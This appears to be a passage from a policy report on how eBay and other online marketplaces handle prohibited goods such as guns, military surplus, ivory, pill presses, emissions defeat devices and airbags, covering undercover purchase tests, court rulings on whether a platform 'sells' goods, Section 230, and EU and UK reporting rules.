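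eBay treated military goods more strictly than commercial goods with military uses. For items on the US Munitions List, which the State Department maintains, it required both buyer and seller to be in the United States. Some of these items can lawfully go abroad with a license, but eBay had no practical way to check licenses, so it allowed no exports at all. For goods under the EAR, which now cover AI chips, it only sent buyers and sellers a warning. "We are not actually blocking the item," Carson said, because eBay did not know whether the controls applied to a particular item or to which countries. The marketplace also did not check users' names against terrorist lists. It left that to PayPal, which eBay then owned.

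Blocking a listing can also deprive police of a lead. Carson said that when eLVIS rejected an item, eBay had nothing to refer to the police because the listing had never appeared. The company did track what kinds of items users tried to list and how often. To find out who was trying to sell controlled goods, an authority would need eBay to report the attempts it blocked.

### Guns on eBay and Craigslist

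When eBay banned guns, it explained that online sellers "cannot readily guarantee that buyers meet all the qualifications" for owning one. The City of New York quoted this in *Point, Click, Fire* (2011), its report on an investigation of online gun sales under Mayor Michael Bloomberg, a gun-control advocate. The investigators searched eBay several times and found no guns for sale. On Craigslist they found 1,792 gun advertisements over 45 days, from sellers in 49 states. Users had flagged only 584 of them, about a third. A third-party guide that Craigslist linked to told users to email the company about "really dangerous" items such as prescription drugs, but not about ordinary gun advertisements.

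The contrast between eBay and Craigslist suggests that a ban removes few listings unless the operator enforces it. But Craigslist was free and local, so it would have suited someone selling a gun for cash even if both sites had enforced their rules equally well. The eBay searches may also have missed guns that sellers described as something else.

eBay's ban did not cover everything a gunman might want, either. The student who killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in 2007 bought at least five ammunition clips on eBay. He bought one of his pistols from an online retailer, after passing a background check that should have stopped him.

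Plenty of guns were for sale on other sites. The City of New York counted more than 25,000 listings on ten websites, including 13,660 on Armslist. GunBroker, a gun auction site, reported about $12 million in sales in its first full year, shortly after eBay's ban, and had reached $1 billion in total by 2009. These figures show that sellers had alternatives to eBay. They are also consistent with the ban having pushed sellers toward specialist sites, but online shopping of every kind was growing quickly, and the figures don't track individual sellers, so they don't show how many moved from eBay.

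The city also compared Craigslist gun advertisements with the movement of crime guns between states. Each additional advertisement per 100,000 residents was associated with about 17.6 more crime guns per 100,000 residents traced to other states in a year. The advertisements can hardly explain such a large difference, since each extra one in the 45-day count would mean only about eight a year if people kept posting at the same rate. States with many Craigslist gun advertisements probably also had more guns or looser laws.

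### Undercover tests of gun sellers

New York also tested whether private sellers would knowingly break the law. Over 18 days in 2011, 15 investigators contacted 125 sellers in 14 states. The investigator asked about the gun, confirmed that the seller was not a licensed dealer and agreed on a price. He then said that he "probably couldn't pass a background check" and asked whether the seller would still meet him. That statement would make the sale illegal, but 77 of the 125 sellers (62%) agreed to it. The investigators met five of them and bought a gun from each.

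In a later test, GAO's agents could not buy a gun from any private seller on the ordinary web. GAO's *Internet Firearm Sales* (2017) describes 72 attempts through gun forums and classified advertisements. Fifty-six sellers refused, 29 because they would not ship a gun and 27 after the agent explained why the law barred him from having one. In five attempts, the website froze the agent's account. The remaining 11 sellers appeared to be running scams, and two of them took the agents' money without sending anything. Agents bought two guns in seven attempts on the dark web, which requires special software to access, but they did not mention any legal bar to those sellers.

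The two tests differed in several ways that could explain the results:

| | New York City, 2011 | GAO, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| What the buyer disclosed | He "probably couldn't pass" a check | A specific legal bar, such as a felony conviction |
| Delivery | In person, for cash | Often by shipping, sometimes across state lines |
| Choice of sellers | Many gun posts, models common in crime, or direct contact details | Recent advertisements within a set price range |
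| What counted as a sale | The seller agreed to meet | The agent received the gun |

The request for shipping probably mattered a great deal. Interstate sales have to go through a dealer, so a seller who refused to ship might still have met the same buyer in a parking lot. New York's broader definition of a sale probably mattered less, since all five sellers the investigators tried to meet went through with it.

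The 27 refusals based on the buyer's legal status are harder to dismiss, and they suggest that many private sellers will turn down someone who openly admits to a felony conviction or a similar bar. NRA-ILA went further, calling private sellers "overwhelmingly knowledgeable, conscientious, and self-policing" based on GAO's results. But GAO warned that its tests were illustrative and should not be generalized. New York's sample was not random either, because the city chose sellers who seemed more likely to be a problem.

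Neither experiment tested the most obvious tactic for a prohibited buyer who finds a local seller, which is to say nothing about his record and hope the seller doesn't ask.

Some of New York's results for smaller groups have received more weight than their sample sizes justify. According to Goldman's *Wisconsin Appeals Court Blows Open Big Holes in Section 230*, Yasmeen Daniel's complaint against Armslist cited a survey in which 67% of private online sellers in Wisconsin were willing to sell to a buyer they believed would fail a background check. That figure matches New York's result for Wisconsin, where four of the six sellers the city tested agreed to sell.

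Both tests measured how sellers behave after a buyer has found them, so they are weak evidence of whether item bans reduce sales. In New York, though, 14 of 17 sellers on Craigslist, which prohibited guns, agreed to the illegal sale, compared with 34 of 63 on Armslist, which allowed them. A weakly enforced ban may drive away sellers who follow rules and leave a smaller group who don't, but 17 sellers are too few to establish this.

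In GAO's test, websites that allowed gun advertisements froze five accounts after the buyer disclosed that he was legally barred from buying a gun or asked for interstate shipment. A gun site can therefore act against a suspicious buyer without banning guns, provided that its operator sees the conversation or someone reports it.

### Military surplus

GAO had tested eBay and Craigslist a decade earlier. Between January 2007 and March 2008, its investigators used false identities to buy a dozen sensitive military items, most of them on the two sites. The items included parts for the F-14 fighter, night-vision goggles, body armor and a suit that protects against chemical and biological attacks. The Defense Department considered all of them Munitions List items, which are subject to export restrictions, and many had been stolen from the military. Kutz testified that sellers shipped them "no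 questions asked" and that neither site had removed the advertisements.

eBay's rules prohibited stolen goods and mentioned military equipment that should have been destroyed or disabled before sale. A keyword filter couldn't enforce these rules well, because the same words described legal and illegal goods. An eBay official told investigators that body armor was a difficult case, since people could lawfully sell some of it, and that the fraud team did not scan listings for armor stolen from the military. Nor did the sites have much to fear from prosecutors. In GAO's view, no relevant federal criminal law applied to them, because they never took possession of the goods, set the price or delivered them.

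The sellers' own checks were unreliable too. A retired Marine colonel who sold night-vision goggles on eBay said he asked every buyer about US citizenship, but he did not ask the undercover investigator. A shop owner near the military academy at West Point told investigators he sold infrared identification patches only to military personnel and always asked for proof. A few days later, his online store sold several patches to an investigator without asking for proof.

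Some items on the two sites may have gone abroad. Iran was the only country still flying F-14s, and the person who sold GAO an F-14 antenna had accepted winning bids from Bulgaria, Hong Kong and Russia on other items. A seller in Texas completed auctions for more than 600 items related to body armor, worth about $60,000, and the winning bidders included people in Hong Kong, Poland and Taiwan. Another seller advertised that his Kevlar helmets could not be exported, but foreign bidders won some of his auctions. He told investigators that he canceled those sales.

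GAO could see these patterns because eBay gave it the sellers' account histories without requiring a subpoena. Craigslist required one for such information and, as a classifieds site, would also have had no comparable record of completed auctions. The eBay histories do not prove that anyone exported military goods illegally, and GAO did not check whether the items had left the country.

The purchases showed that buyers could obtain prohibited goods despite eBay's rules. They did not show how many similar listings eBay had blocked, and Kutz called the results a "snapshot". Computerworld's *Stolen US military gear sold on eBay, Craigslist* quotes an eBay lawyer as saying the company had the most proactive tools against illegal activity of any major internet business. Craigslist's chief executive disputed what GAO had implied about his site.

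A website that sold surplus for the Defense Department did better. It had let sensitive items through in 2005 and 2006, but by July 2007 its staff or the department's regularly noticed and removed the items that GAO's investigators had spotted, before anyone bought them. The department assigns each item a code that indicates whether it must be destroyed or disabled before disposal. An eBay employee looking at a photograph of a used vest usually had no such code. By 2014, eBay was screening for some Munitions List items by name and part number, which works only if the seller gives them accurately.

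### Ivory and code words

Researchers have studied eBay's ivory ban more closely than its other bans. The CITES treaty has banned international commercial trade in elephant ivory since 1990, but Britain and other countries still allowed some domestic sales. eBay at first looked for listings that offered to ship ivory abroad, but ivory still appeared on the site. The International Fund for Animal Welfare (IFAW) counted 440 ivory items on eBay.com in one week and 678 in a week nine months later, Scientific American reported. In 2008 eBay announced a worldwide ban starting the following year. Scientific American's *Un-Netting Trade in Endangered Species* notes an exception for objects made before 1900 that contained only a little ivory, such as pianos with ivory keys.

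Some sellers responded by listing ivory under code words. Alfino and Roberts (2018), in *Code word usage in the online ivory trade*, searched eBay's British, French, Italian and Spanish sites for 19 of these words in early 2017. They checked photographs for Schreger lines, a cross-hatched pattern that distinguishes elephant ivory from bone and plastic, and found 183 ivory items from 113 sellers. Two of the sellers falsely stated that their listings complied with eBay's rules. Six code words accounted for nearly 80% of the items, and sellers in the four countries tended to favor the same ones.

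Most listings that contain the six code words are probably lawful. Searches for those words produced 15,152 advertisements, of which only about one in 80 was recognizably ivory. The true share was probably somewhat higher, since Schreger lines don't show in every photograph. A filter that rejected every listing with a code word would block many carvings made of real bone or other permitted materials. Having employees review all the listings would avoid this problem but cost much more.

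About three-quarters of these sellers offered only one ivory item. Yeo, McCrea and Roberts (2017), in *A novel application of mark-recapture to examine behaviour*, also found many sporadic single-item sales in the online ivory trade, alongside persistent sellers with more stock. They suggested that a warning could help where occasional sellers did not understand the rules, and that enforcement agencies should concentrate on persistent sellers. A seller who writes "ox bone" beside a photograph of ivory may already know the rules, but could also have misidentified an inherited carving.

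The clearest evidence on removals comes from *Disguising Elephant Ivory as Other Materials in the Online Trade*, a study by Venturini and Roberts of netsuke, small carvings that Japanese men once used to hang containers from a kimono sash. Many old netsuke are ivory. Venturini and Roberts searched for "netsuke" instead of a material, so they could find ivory whatever the seller had called it. In March 2018 they recorded 3,214 netsuke listings on eBay's British site and judged from photographs that 72 were probably elephant ivory. Sellers had described 42 of these as some kind of bone. Only one seller on the site admitted to selling ivory, which he spelled "IVERY".

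A month later, 38 of the 72 had sold and one had disappeared before its sale ended. Eight other netsuke had disappeared before the researchers could examine the photographs. Even if all eight were ivory and eBay had removed all nine missing listings, it would have caught only nine of 80 items, or about 11%. Many of the unsold items had been relisted. Few other studies have tracked listings through to sale, and this one found that disguised ivory was more likely to sell than to be taken down.

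The 11% figure covers only ivory that had already passed eBay's filter. The researchers could not see listings that the filter had rejected before they appeared, which probably included most of those that used the word "ivory" openly, so the figure does not show what share of attempted sales the ban stopped. Identifying ivory from photographs is also uncertain. In a trial of 100 items, the two assessors agreed only moderately at first, though much better after discussing their differences.

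Another team tracked sales of items described as "bovine bone" on eBay's British site for three months in 2018. The BBC's *Elephant tusk ivory sold on eBay a decade after self-imposed ban* reports that buyers purchased 632 pieces and that the team identified more than 500 as ivory. If these identifications were right, the label helped buyers find ivory. Buyers have to be able to recognize a code word, so marketplace operators can search for it too.

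None of these studies compared sales before and after eBay's ban, so they cannot show how much ivory the ban kept off the market. The ban probably made ivory harder to find for casual shoppers, who would not think to search for code words such as "cow bone", but collectors who knew those words could still buy it.

### The British ivory law and recent counts

Britain later made most dealing in elephant ivory a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison. The law took effect in June 2022, and IFAW surveyed the same online marketplaces before and after. *Impact of UK Ivory Act 2018* (Pimont and Castaño Martinez, 2023) reports that advertisements for ivory, including ivory from other animals, fell by about 66% between 2021 and early 2023. They fell by more than 90% on two antiques sites but by only 27% on eBay. The combined share of advertisements on eBay and Etsy rose from a third to three-quarters.

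This tested the new law, not eBay's ban, which had existed since 2009. The difference between the sites makes sense if dealers on the antiques sites had been selling ivory openly and stopped when it became illegal. On eBay, sellers willing to ignore the company's rules were already disguising their goods, though the prospect of prison presumably still deterred some of them.

IFAW also looked for signs that sellers had moved to social media. In June 2023 it found 110 advertisements there, many of which led to other websites. This suggests that no large public trade had developed on social media, but IFAW had not surveyed those sites before the law took effect, and it could not see inside private groups or detect sales that had moved offline.

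Outside reports helped eBay enforce its ban. IFAW told the company about 103 suspicious items from the 2023 survey. eBay had already removed 36 of them and 12 had sold, and it took down the rest after receiving the list. Specialists who recognize ivory in a photograph can evidently find listings that the company's own checks miss.

Marketplaces usually measure their success by how much they block. WWF's *How eBay blocked 257,000 listings that violated prohibited wildlife policies in 2020* credits eBay's use of keywords from conservation groups and academics. eBay blocked or removed more than 389,000 items in 2021, according to Born Free (2022), an animal-welfare charity, and more than 350,000 in 2022, according to Pimont and Castaño Martinez. The company reported about one million potential violations for 2024, according to Mongabay's *Endangered shark trophies dominate the online wildlife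 trade, study finds* (2025). The same article describes a study in which eBay carried 81% of 546 listings for wildlife trophies, but the data came from 2018, before eBay adopted broader rules, so the study can't show whether those rules work.

Companies in an industry coalition against wildlife trafficking reported blocking 63.3 million listings and suspected sellers from 2018 to the end of 2025, up from the 24.1 million they had reported in 2024. Grange, in *How AI is helping keep endangered species offline and in the wild*, attributes much of the increase to AI detection by companies such as Alibaba and Meta. Some models now search photographs for Schreger lines, a pattern in ivory. They could catch ivory that sellers have labeled as bone, which keyword filters often miss. Sellers may respond with blurrier photographs or angles that hide the pattern.

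Blocked listings can increase because filters improve, the rules cover more species or more people try to sell prohibited goods. A seller could have four descriptions blocked, adding four to the total, and still make the sale with a fifth. eBay's records could show how often this happens, because the company can see whether an account with a blocked listing later sells a similar object under a different description. To track sellers who leave for another site, eBay and that site would have to compare records. According to the National Research Council, Carson acknowledged at the 2014 workshop that solving a problem on eBay would come nowhere near solving it across the internet.

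## Two federal cases against eBay: pill presses and emissions defeat devices

eBay's bans on guns and ivory were its own rules, so weak enforcement carried little legal risk. Some federal statutes do carry penalties, and the Justice Department has twice tried to apply them to eBay over goods that its users sold. In January 2024 eBay agreed to pay $59 million to settle claims about machines that make pills. Eight months later it defeated a suit over devices that disable the pollution controls on cars and trucks, along with pesticides and paint stripper. eBay displays goods and takes the payment but doesn't own what it lists, and both disputes raised the question of whether such a company "distributes" or "sells" anything.

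### Reporting duties for pill presses

A pill press compacts powder into tablets, and an encapsulating machine fills capsules. Both have legitimate medical, commercial and scientific uses. Traffickers also press fentanyl, a powerful opioid, into tablets that look like oxycodone or Xanax, using dies that stamp a drug company's markings on each pill.

The Controlled Substances Act regulates sales of these machines. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) sets out the seller's duties in *Regulated Machines (Tableting and Encapsulating)*. Once a customer places an order, the seller must identify the buyer and report the order orally to the local DEA office. Within 15 days of shipping the machine, the seller must file a written report, Form 452, which counts as filed only once DEA has reviewed it and issued a transaction number. For two years, the seller must keep a record of the date, the parties,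 the machine and how it changed hands. Importers and exporters must report at least 15 days before the machine reaches the port and can't go ahead until they have a transaction number.

Buyers have to prove their identity. For individuals and cash purchases, DEA's *Notification of Reports for Regulated Machine Import/Export/Domestic Transfer* (2026) requires at least a signature, a driver's license and one other form of identification.

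Federal law does not require transfer reports like these even from a licensed gun dealer who sells a single ordinary handgun. The lawyer John Gilbert (2024) notes in *Stop the Presses!* that a person who sells a pill press needs no DEA registration. The seller must still report every sale. The rules have no exception for someone who sells one used machine, and DEA addresses its notice to individuals as well as businesses. A private sale of a pill press should therefore leave a record if the seller knows and obeys the law.

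### The $59 million settlement

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* with eBay covers October 2015 to January 2024. The government alleged that eBay users had sold thousands of pill presses to buyers in the United States, and that eBay had neither verified the buyers' identities nor reported any of the sales. Each press could make thousands of pills an hour, and the vast majority went to residential addresses. Hundreds of buyers also bought counterfeit dies, some with the "M30" mark of a 30-milligram oxycodone tablet. Prosecutors later won drug-trafficking cases against many people who had bought presses on eBay.

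A seller who shipped a pill press to someone's home might not have known that the same person had bought an M30 die from another seller. eBay could have seen both purchases and the delivery address in its records.

eBay agreed to pay but denied that these parts of the Controlled Substances Act applied to it. DEA's *eBay to Pay $59 Million to Settle Controlled Substances Act Allegations* (2024) describes the settlement as the fourth-largest under the Act and the first with an e-commerce company. It also acknowledges that nobody has determined whether eBay was liable. eBay (2024) said it had started removing presses and dies years before the government took an interest, and that it had kept tens of thousands of potentially problematic listings off the site. Partnership for Safe Medicines' *eBay and the Department of Justice settle over pill press sales* (2024), from a group that campaigns against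 counterfeit drugs, also credits eBay with suppressing these sales. Both accounts could be right if most of the sales took place in the early years, but the agreement doesn't break them down by date.

The agreement required eBay to keep banning pill presses, encapsulating machines and counterfeit dies, and to send the Justice Department and DEA quarterly reports for three years, until the end of January 2027. It did not require eBay to start checking buyers or filing Form 452. The reports cover completed sales that broke the ban, including the buyer's and seller's accounts, and sellers whom eBay suspended for breaking it. If eBay's filter rejects a listing and the company doesn't suspend the seller, eBay doesn't have to report the attempt. DEA therefore gets some, but not all, of the information that police used to miss because of the filter.

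The Partnership for Safe Medicines predicted that other marketplaces would also ban the machines to avoid the paperwork, and that sales would move to foreign sites that American regulators struggle to reach. Amazon had already agreed to a ban by August 2020, according to Gilbert. Congress wanted a record of who buys the machines, but a marketplace that bans them has almost no sales to report.

### Whether eBay was a "regulated person"

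The reporting duties apply to a "regulated person", which the U.S. Code's *§ 802. Definitions* defines as someone who "manufactures, distributes, imports, or exports" one of the machines, or who acts as a broker or trader in an international transaction. The settlement agreement does not specify which of these roles eBay played.

The Partnership for Safe Medicines thinks the government treated eBay as a broker, apparently for the first time in a case about an online marketplace. The word describes eBay's business fairly well, but the statute uses it only for international transactions. At best, this theory explains a duty to report presses that crossed a national border, but not one that a seller in Ohio shipped to a buyer in Tennessee.

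For domestic sales, the government would have needed to show that eBay "distributes" the machines. The Act defines distributing as delivering "a controlled substance or a listed chemical", and a pill press is neither. If a court applied that definition anyway, its breadth would help the government, because delivery includes a "constructive" transfer "whether or not there exists an agency relationship". eBay could reply that only the seller transferred anything. If a court used the ordinary meaning instead, it would have to decide whether a company can distribute a machine by listing it and collecting the payment.

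The Act regulates each "distribution, receipt, sale, importation, or exportation" of chemicals used to make drugs, but it leaves out "sale" for machines. A Senate bill described in Congress Docket's *Regulation of certain machines* would add sales and deliveries of machines and require serial numbers on machines and their critical parts. The bill would clearly cover ordinary sellers, but it would cover eBay only if eBay itself sells or delivers what its users list.

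Gilbert thought the settlement reopened the question of how far such rules apply to a platform that only facilitates a sale. The settlement could not resolve that question, because settlements set no precedent.

### The suit over defeat devices, pesticides and paint stripper

Four months before that settlement, the Justice Department had sued eBay in federal court in Brooklyn on behalf of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The department's *United States Files Civil Complaint Against eBay* quotes an official as saying that the laws apply to online retailers "just as they do to brick-and-mortar stores". eBay called the suit "entirely unprecedented".

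The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2023) relied on three environmental laws. The government alleged that eBay had unlawfully sold or distributed:

- 343,011 defeat devices, under the Clean Air Act
- at least 23,000 pesticides that were unregistered, misbranded or restricted to certified users
- 5,614 paint-stripping products containing methylene chloride, a solvent that can kill people who inhale it

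A typical defeat device is a "delete kit" for diesel pickups. It removes emissions equipment such as the soot filter and may include software that hides the change from the truck's diagnostic system. The EPA found in tests that removing a vehicle's emissions controls can multiply its nitrogen oxide emissions by up to 300. Some sellers were open about what they were selling, unlike the ivory sellers who wrote "ox bone". One listing in the complaint had "EGR DPF Delete Kit" in its title, naming the two emissions systems the kit would defeat.

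The Clean Air Act allowed a penalty of up to $5,580 per device, so the theoretical maximum was about $1.9 billion. For the pesticides and paint stripper, the government asked only for court orders. In June 2020, EPA had already ordered eBay to stop selling certain pesticides. When it expanded the order a year later, it found 20 of the original products still for sale.

The government argued mainly that eBay controlled each transaction. Buyers paid eBay, which took its fee and passed the rest to the seller. eBay supplied product photographs and descriptions for some listings, recommended items to shoppers, emailed them coupons, refunded them if goods didn't arrive, and forbade buyers and sellers to complete deals elsewhere.

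### What it means to sell

In *United States v. eBay Inc* (2024), Judge Orelia Merchant dismissed every claim. The Clean Air Act doesn't define "sell", so she looked for its ordinary meaning. The government argued that it means exchanging something for money, while eBay argued that it means transferring title or possession for a price. Merchant agreed with eBay, so she read an offer to sell as an offer to transfer title.

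She relied partly on the jeweler Tiffany's earlier lawsuit against eBay over counterfeits. The courts in that case held that the fraudulent vendors, not eBay, had sold the goods, in part because buyers and sellers arranged payment between themselves. By 2023 buyers paid eBay directly, but Merchant thought this made no difference because eBay "still never physically possesses goods".

The complaint gives some reason to doubt that statement. It describes a center in Kentucky where eBay received goods that American sellers had sold abroad, and says EPA inspectors watched eBay repackage and ship them in 2018. Merchant's opinion doesn't discuss the center. Even if she had accepted that eBay possessed those goods, that would have helped the government only with items that passed through such a center.

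Her definition is reasonable but not the only one possible. People say a real-estate agent sells houses, though the agent doesn't own them. But a definition that covered everyone who helps exchange goods for money might also cover a credit card company.

The Clean Air Act also prohibits "causing" a sale, which seems to fit a marketplace better. Merchant held that eBay's services gave people reasons to sell defeat devices on eBay, but not to sell them in the first place. She took this reasoning from a case about discriminatory housing advertisements on Craigslist, where nothing in the service had encouraged anyone to discriminate. The comparison is weaker for recommendations and coupons, because they are aimed at buyers and every sale needs a buyer. Merchant considered them and concluded that they only helped buyers and sellers trade more efficiently.

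### Paint stripper and Section 230

The government came closest to winning on paint stripper. EPA's rule barred retailers from distributing methylene chloride products for removing paint, and distribution included introducing a product "into commerce". eBay argued that this happens only once, for example when a manufacturer first sells to a wholesaler. Merchant disagreed, citing a food and drug case that had applied similar words to a whole transaction regardless of who held title. She found it plausible that eBay was both a distributor and a retailer.

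Section 230 still barred the claim. The government said it was suing over eBay's own conduct, but eBay answered that there would be no case if it had removed the listings. Merchant agreed, and held that payment processing and automatic emails did not materially contribute to what made the products unlawful. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had used much the same test in *Daniel*. Goldman points out in *eBay Isn’t Liable for Merchants’ Sales of Items That Violate Environmental Laws* that Section 230's exception for criminal cases did not help the government, because its suit was civil.

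The government appealed, according to *EPA Appeals Dismissal of Suit Against eBay* by Sidley, a law firm that represented eBay against Tiffany. The government never filed its opening brief. In February 2025 it asked for more time, calling the issues "significant" and "potentially far-reaching", according to Sidley's *EPA Drops Suit Against eBay* (2025). On April 24 it dropped the appeal with eBay's consent, and each side paid its own costs, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Unopposed Motion for Voluntary Dismissal* (2025). The dismissal of the suit stands, but a trial court's ruling doesn't bind other judges.

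The government continued with a similar appeal against EZ Lynk, which sold a device that could defeat a vehicle's emissions controls when a driver paired it with another company's software. In August 2025 the federal appeals court that covers New York refused to dismiss that case under Section 230. According to Sidley's *Second Circuit Clarifies Scope of Communications Decency Act Immunity* (2025), the government had adequately alleged that EZ Lynk "directly and materially contributed to" the unlawful software. The decision shows that Section 230 doesn't protect every company that calls itself a platform. But the ruling probably wouldn't have saved the case against eBay, because eBay offered the same payment and listing tools for lawful goods and did not make the devices.

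### The two statutes compared

| | Controlled Substances Act (pill presses) | Clean Air Act (defeat devices) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | A person who "manufactures, distributes, imports, or exports" a machine, or a broker or trader in an international transaction | "Any person" |
| What triggers the duty | Distributing, importing or exporting a machine | Making, selling, offering to sell or installing a device, or causing any of these |
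| What the person must know | The buyer's identity, which the seller has to check | That the device is for defeating emissions controls; it is enough that the person should have known |
| What the person must report | Each transaction, orally and on Form 452 | Nothing, because the sale itself is illegal |

Merchant's reading of "sell" would not have decided the pill-press case, because the Controlled Substances Act uses the word "distribute". The pesticide law also prohibits distribution, but the government had argued only that eBay sold pesticides or offered to sell them, so she did not interpret "distribute" on its own.

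The difference in the last row also affects eBay's Section 230 defense. eBay could have obeyed the drug law without taking down any listing, by checking each buyer's identification, keeping a record and reporting the sale. It could have avoided the environmental claims only by keeping the products off its site, which is much closer to a publisher's decision. So the government had a stronger argument against the defense in the pill-press case. eBay could still have cited *Daniel*, where the court treated a failure to screen buyers as part of publishing, but Armslist, the defendant in that case, had no statutory duty to screen anyone and didn't handle payments.

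### Airbags

eBay still argues that it does not sell what its users list. In January 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicle safety, ordered the company to answer questions about airbag inflators from a manufacturer called DTN, which the agency was investigating because they can rupture. eBay (2026) replied in March that it "only acts as a publisher of sellers' listings" and never has custody of the airbags. It cited Merchant's ruling, and a Florida decision from the previous month that had dismissed a lawsuit over an allegedly defective airbag under Section 230.

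eBay also denied that it introduces airbags into interstate commerce, another activity that the vehicle safety law covers. Merchant's ruling is less helpful to eBay on this point, because she had found it plausible that the company introduced paint stripper into commerce. eBay's summary of her decision leaves that out. A court could read the vehicle safety law differently, and eBay could still rely on Section 230 in a civil case.

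The reply also shows how closely a marketplace can control a product without accepting that it is the seller. Only sellers certified by the Automotive Recyclers Association, a trade group, may list airbags, and eBay had approved just 218 of them by March 2026. Each listing must give the identification number of the vehicle the airbag came from and certify that no recall applies. eBay phased in these requirements from 2020.

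eBay's records of past problems are weaker. The agency asked for every listing in the previous ten years where eBay had learned that someone sold a substandard or counterfeit airbag. eBay said it didn't keep the records needed to answer fully, but it gave the agency data on sellers the agency had identified. eBay first heard of a widespread problem with DTN airbags when the agency contacted it in October 2025.

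### Amazon as a distributor

Amazon's role is different when it stores and ships goods for other merchants, a service it calls Fulfilled by Amazon. In July 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission, a federal agency that can order recalls, ruled that this service made Amazon a distributor of more than 400,000 hazardous items, including flammable children's sleepwear. Amazon did not have to own the items to be their distributor. According to Goldman, the commission emphasized Amazon's "extensive control" over the goods from the time they reached its warehouse until they reached the customer.

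Amazon had messaged the buyers, told them to throw the products away and given them gift cards. The commission found this inadequate. It ordered Amazon to issue a clearer notice to both the public and the original buyers, and to give refunds only after a buyer had returned or destroyed the item.

Goldman thinks the order may be consistent with the eBay ruling, since Amazon possessed the goods and Judge Merchant found that eBay did not. The product-safety law also covers introducing goods into commerce, and eBay had argued unsuccessfully in the paint-stripper claim that this phrase did not apply to it. But Goldman questions whether courts would uphold the commission's position, since Amazon might invoke Section 230 and judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. The order does not apply to goods that sellers store and ship themselves.

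The commission's reasoning might extend to the Kentucky center described in the complaint against eBay, where the company handled goods on their way to foreign buyers. eBay could reply that its center acted more like a carrier because it received products after they were sold, whereas Amazon stores them before anyone has bought them.

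## Laws that require marketplaces to identify sellers or report sales

Some newer laws avoid the dispute over whether a marketplace like eBay "sells" or "distributes" goods by defining "online marketplace" and giving its operator separate duties. The European Union requires marketplaces to report suspicious purchases of chemicals that can be used to make bombs. American and European consumer laws require marketplaces to identify some of their sellers, and tax laws require them to report what they paid those sellers. For knives, a British law will require the seller, rather than the marketplace, to report large orders to the police.

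### Explosives precursors in the European Union

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019), which has applied since February 2021, covers 18 chemicals. Private individuals may not buy or own nine of them above certain concentrations, such as 12% for hydrogen peroxide, though countries can license people to have stronger versions of some. The other nine, which include acetone, remain on general sale, but sellers have to watch for suspicious buyers.

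Anyone who sells the restricted chemicals must check the customer. A private buyer shows identification and a license, and the seller writes the amount on the license. A business customer provides proof of identity, company details and the intended use, and the seller must consider whether that use fits the business. The seller can skip these questions if the customer answered them within the past year and the new order is similar. The seller keeps the information for 18 months and shows it to inspectors or police on request. Like an American gun dealer's sales records, the information does not go to an authority automatically.

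On an optional form, business customers also promise to pass the chemical on only to someone who makes a similar declaration, so in principle every later buyer makes the same promise. But nobody collects the forms centrally, so an inspector tracing a drum of acid through several owners would have to visit each of them in turn.

The regulation defines an online marketplace as an intermediary through which buyers and sellers can conclude transactions in these chemicals by online contract. The operator must:

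- take measures to ensure that sellers on the site know their obligations
- take measures to help ensure that sellers check the buyers of restricted chemicals
- have procedures for detecting suspicious transactions
- report a suspicious transaction, or an attempt at one, within 24 hours of considering it suspicious

Marketplace operators have a lot of freedom in how they help with buyer checks. They might add a warning to the listing form, for example, or hold the payment until the seller uploads the buyer's license. The reporting duty is firmer. Operators must give their reasons for suspicion and, if possible, the customer's identity, and each country must run a contact point that takes reports day and night.

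Under the European rule, an operator may refuse a suspicious sale but must still report the attempt. eBay's filter blocked listings without leaving anything to refer to the police. The European rule would not fully solve that problem, because it concerns transactions that may lead to bomb-making, and a seller whose listing is blocked before it appears may not have found a buyer to report.

The regulation's warning signs include a customer who cannot explain what the chemical is for, refuses to prove his identity, insists on an unusual form of payment, or orders unusual quantities or combinations. A shopkeeper can notice most of these in person, while a marketplace usually sees only the order, the payment and any messages sent through the site. But a marketplace can use its records to spot combinations of chemicals that one account has bought from different sellers, which no single shopkeeper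 could see.

The 24-hour reporting deadline starts only when a marketplace considers a sale suspicious, so a careless marketplace could avoid reporting by never looking closely. The duty to have detection procedures limits this problem, because an inspector can examine those procedures even if the marketplace has never filed a report. But the procedures need only be "appropriate, reasonable and proportionate", and the regulation leaves penalties to each country.

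Private sellers seem to have the same duties as chemical companies. The regulation applies to any "natural or legal person" who makes the chemicals available on the market, including by giving them away. Guidelines from the European Commission (2020) repeat this wording and add that the rules apply wherever the seller is. On that reading, a hobbyist who sells leftover acetone online must report a suspicious buyer, though few hobbyists probably know this. The issue rarely arises with the restricted chemicals, because a private person without a license can't lawfully own any to resell.

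A classifieds site probably isn't an "online marketplace" under this definition if the parties meet through an advertisement and agree on the sale in person, because they haven't concluded an online contract. The individual seller would still have to report.

There is little public evidence on how well marketplaces comply. Since 2022, countries have had to send the Commission annual counts of suspicious-transaction reports, with online and offline activity listed separately. Even good counts would be hard to interpret, because more reports could mean that sellers are more vigilant or that more people are trying to make bombs. The regulation also required the Commission to evaluate it by February 2, 2026. The Commission appears not to have published an evaluation, and the marketplace duties seem unchanged since 2019.

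An earlier report by the European Commission, on its power to amend the regulation's lists, calls the regulation "a key instrument in the fight against terrorism". It names attacks with homemade explosives in Paris, Brussels, Manchester, London and Lyon, all between 2015 and 2019. The regulation did not yet apply then, so the attacks explain why the EU wanted stricter rules but can't show whether the rules work.

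The previous regulation let countries allow some sales to the public as long as the seller registered the transaction. The EU dropped that option after finding that registration neither deterred nor prevented criminals from buying the chemicals. A record of a sale can help investigators afterward, but it won't necessarily stop a buyer who uses a false name or expects to die before anyone reads it.

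### Bulk knife sales in Britain

Britain's Crime and Policing Act became law on April 29, 2026, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a briefing for police forces by the law firm DWF. One section will require people who sell knives remotely, for example through a website, to report any sale of six or more knives to one buyer, whether in a single order or in several orders within 30 days.

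A separate rule covers kitchen knives sold as a set, meaning at least three knives of different sizes or shapes in one package. The seller need not report one set, but must report two sets, or one set plus five other knives. Orders from different people also count together if they go to the same home. The duty doesn't cover blunt table knives, or sales to buyers who say they are a business and have registered as a company or for value-added tax. A seller who fails to report can be fined, but has a defence if he took all reasonable precautions.

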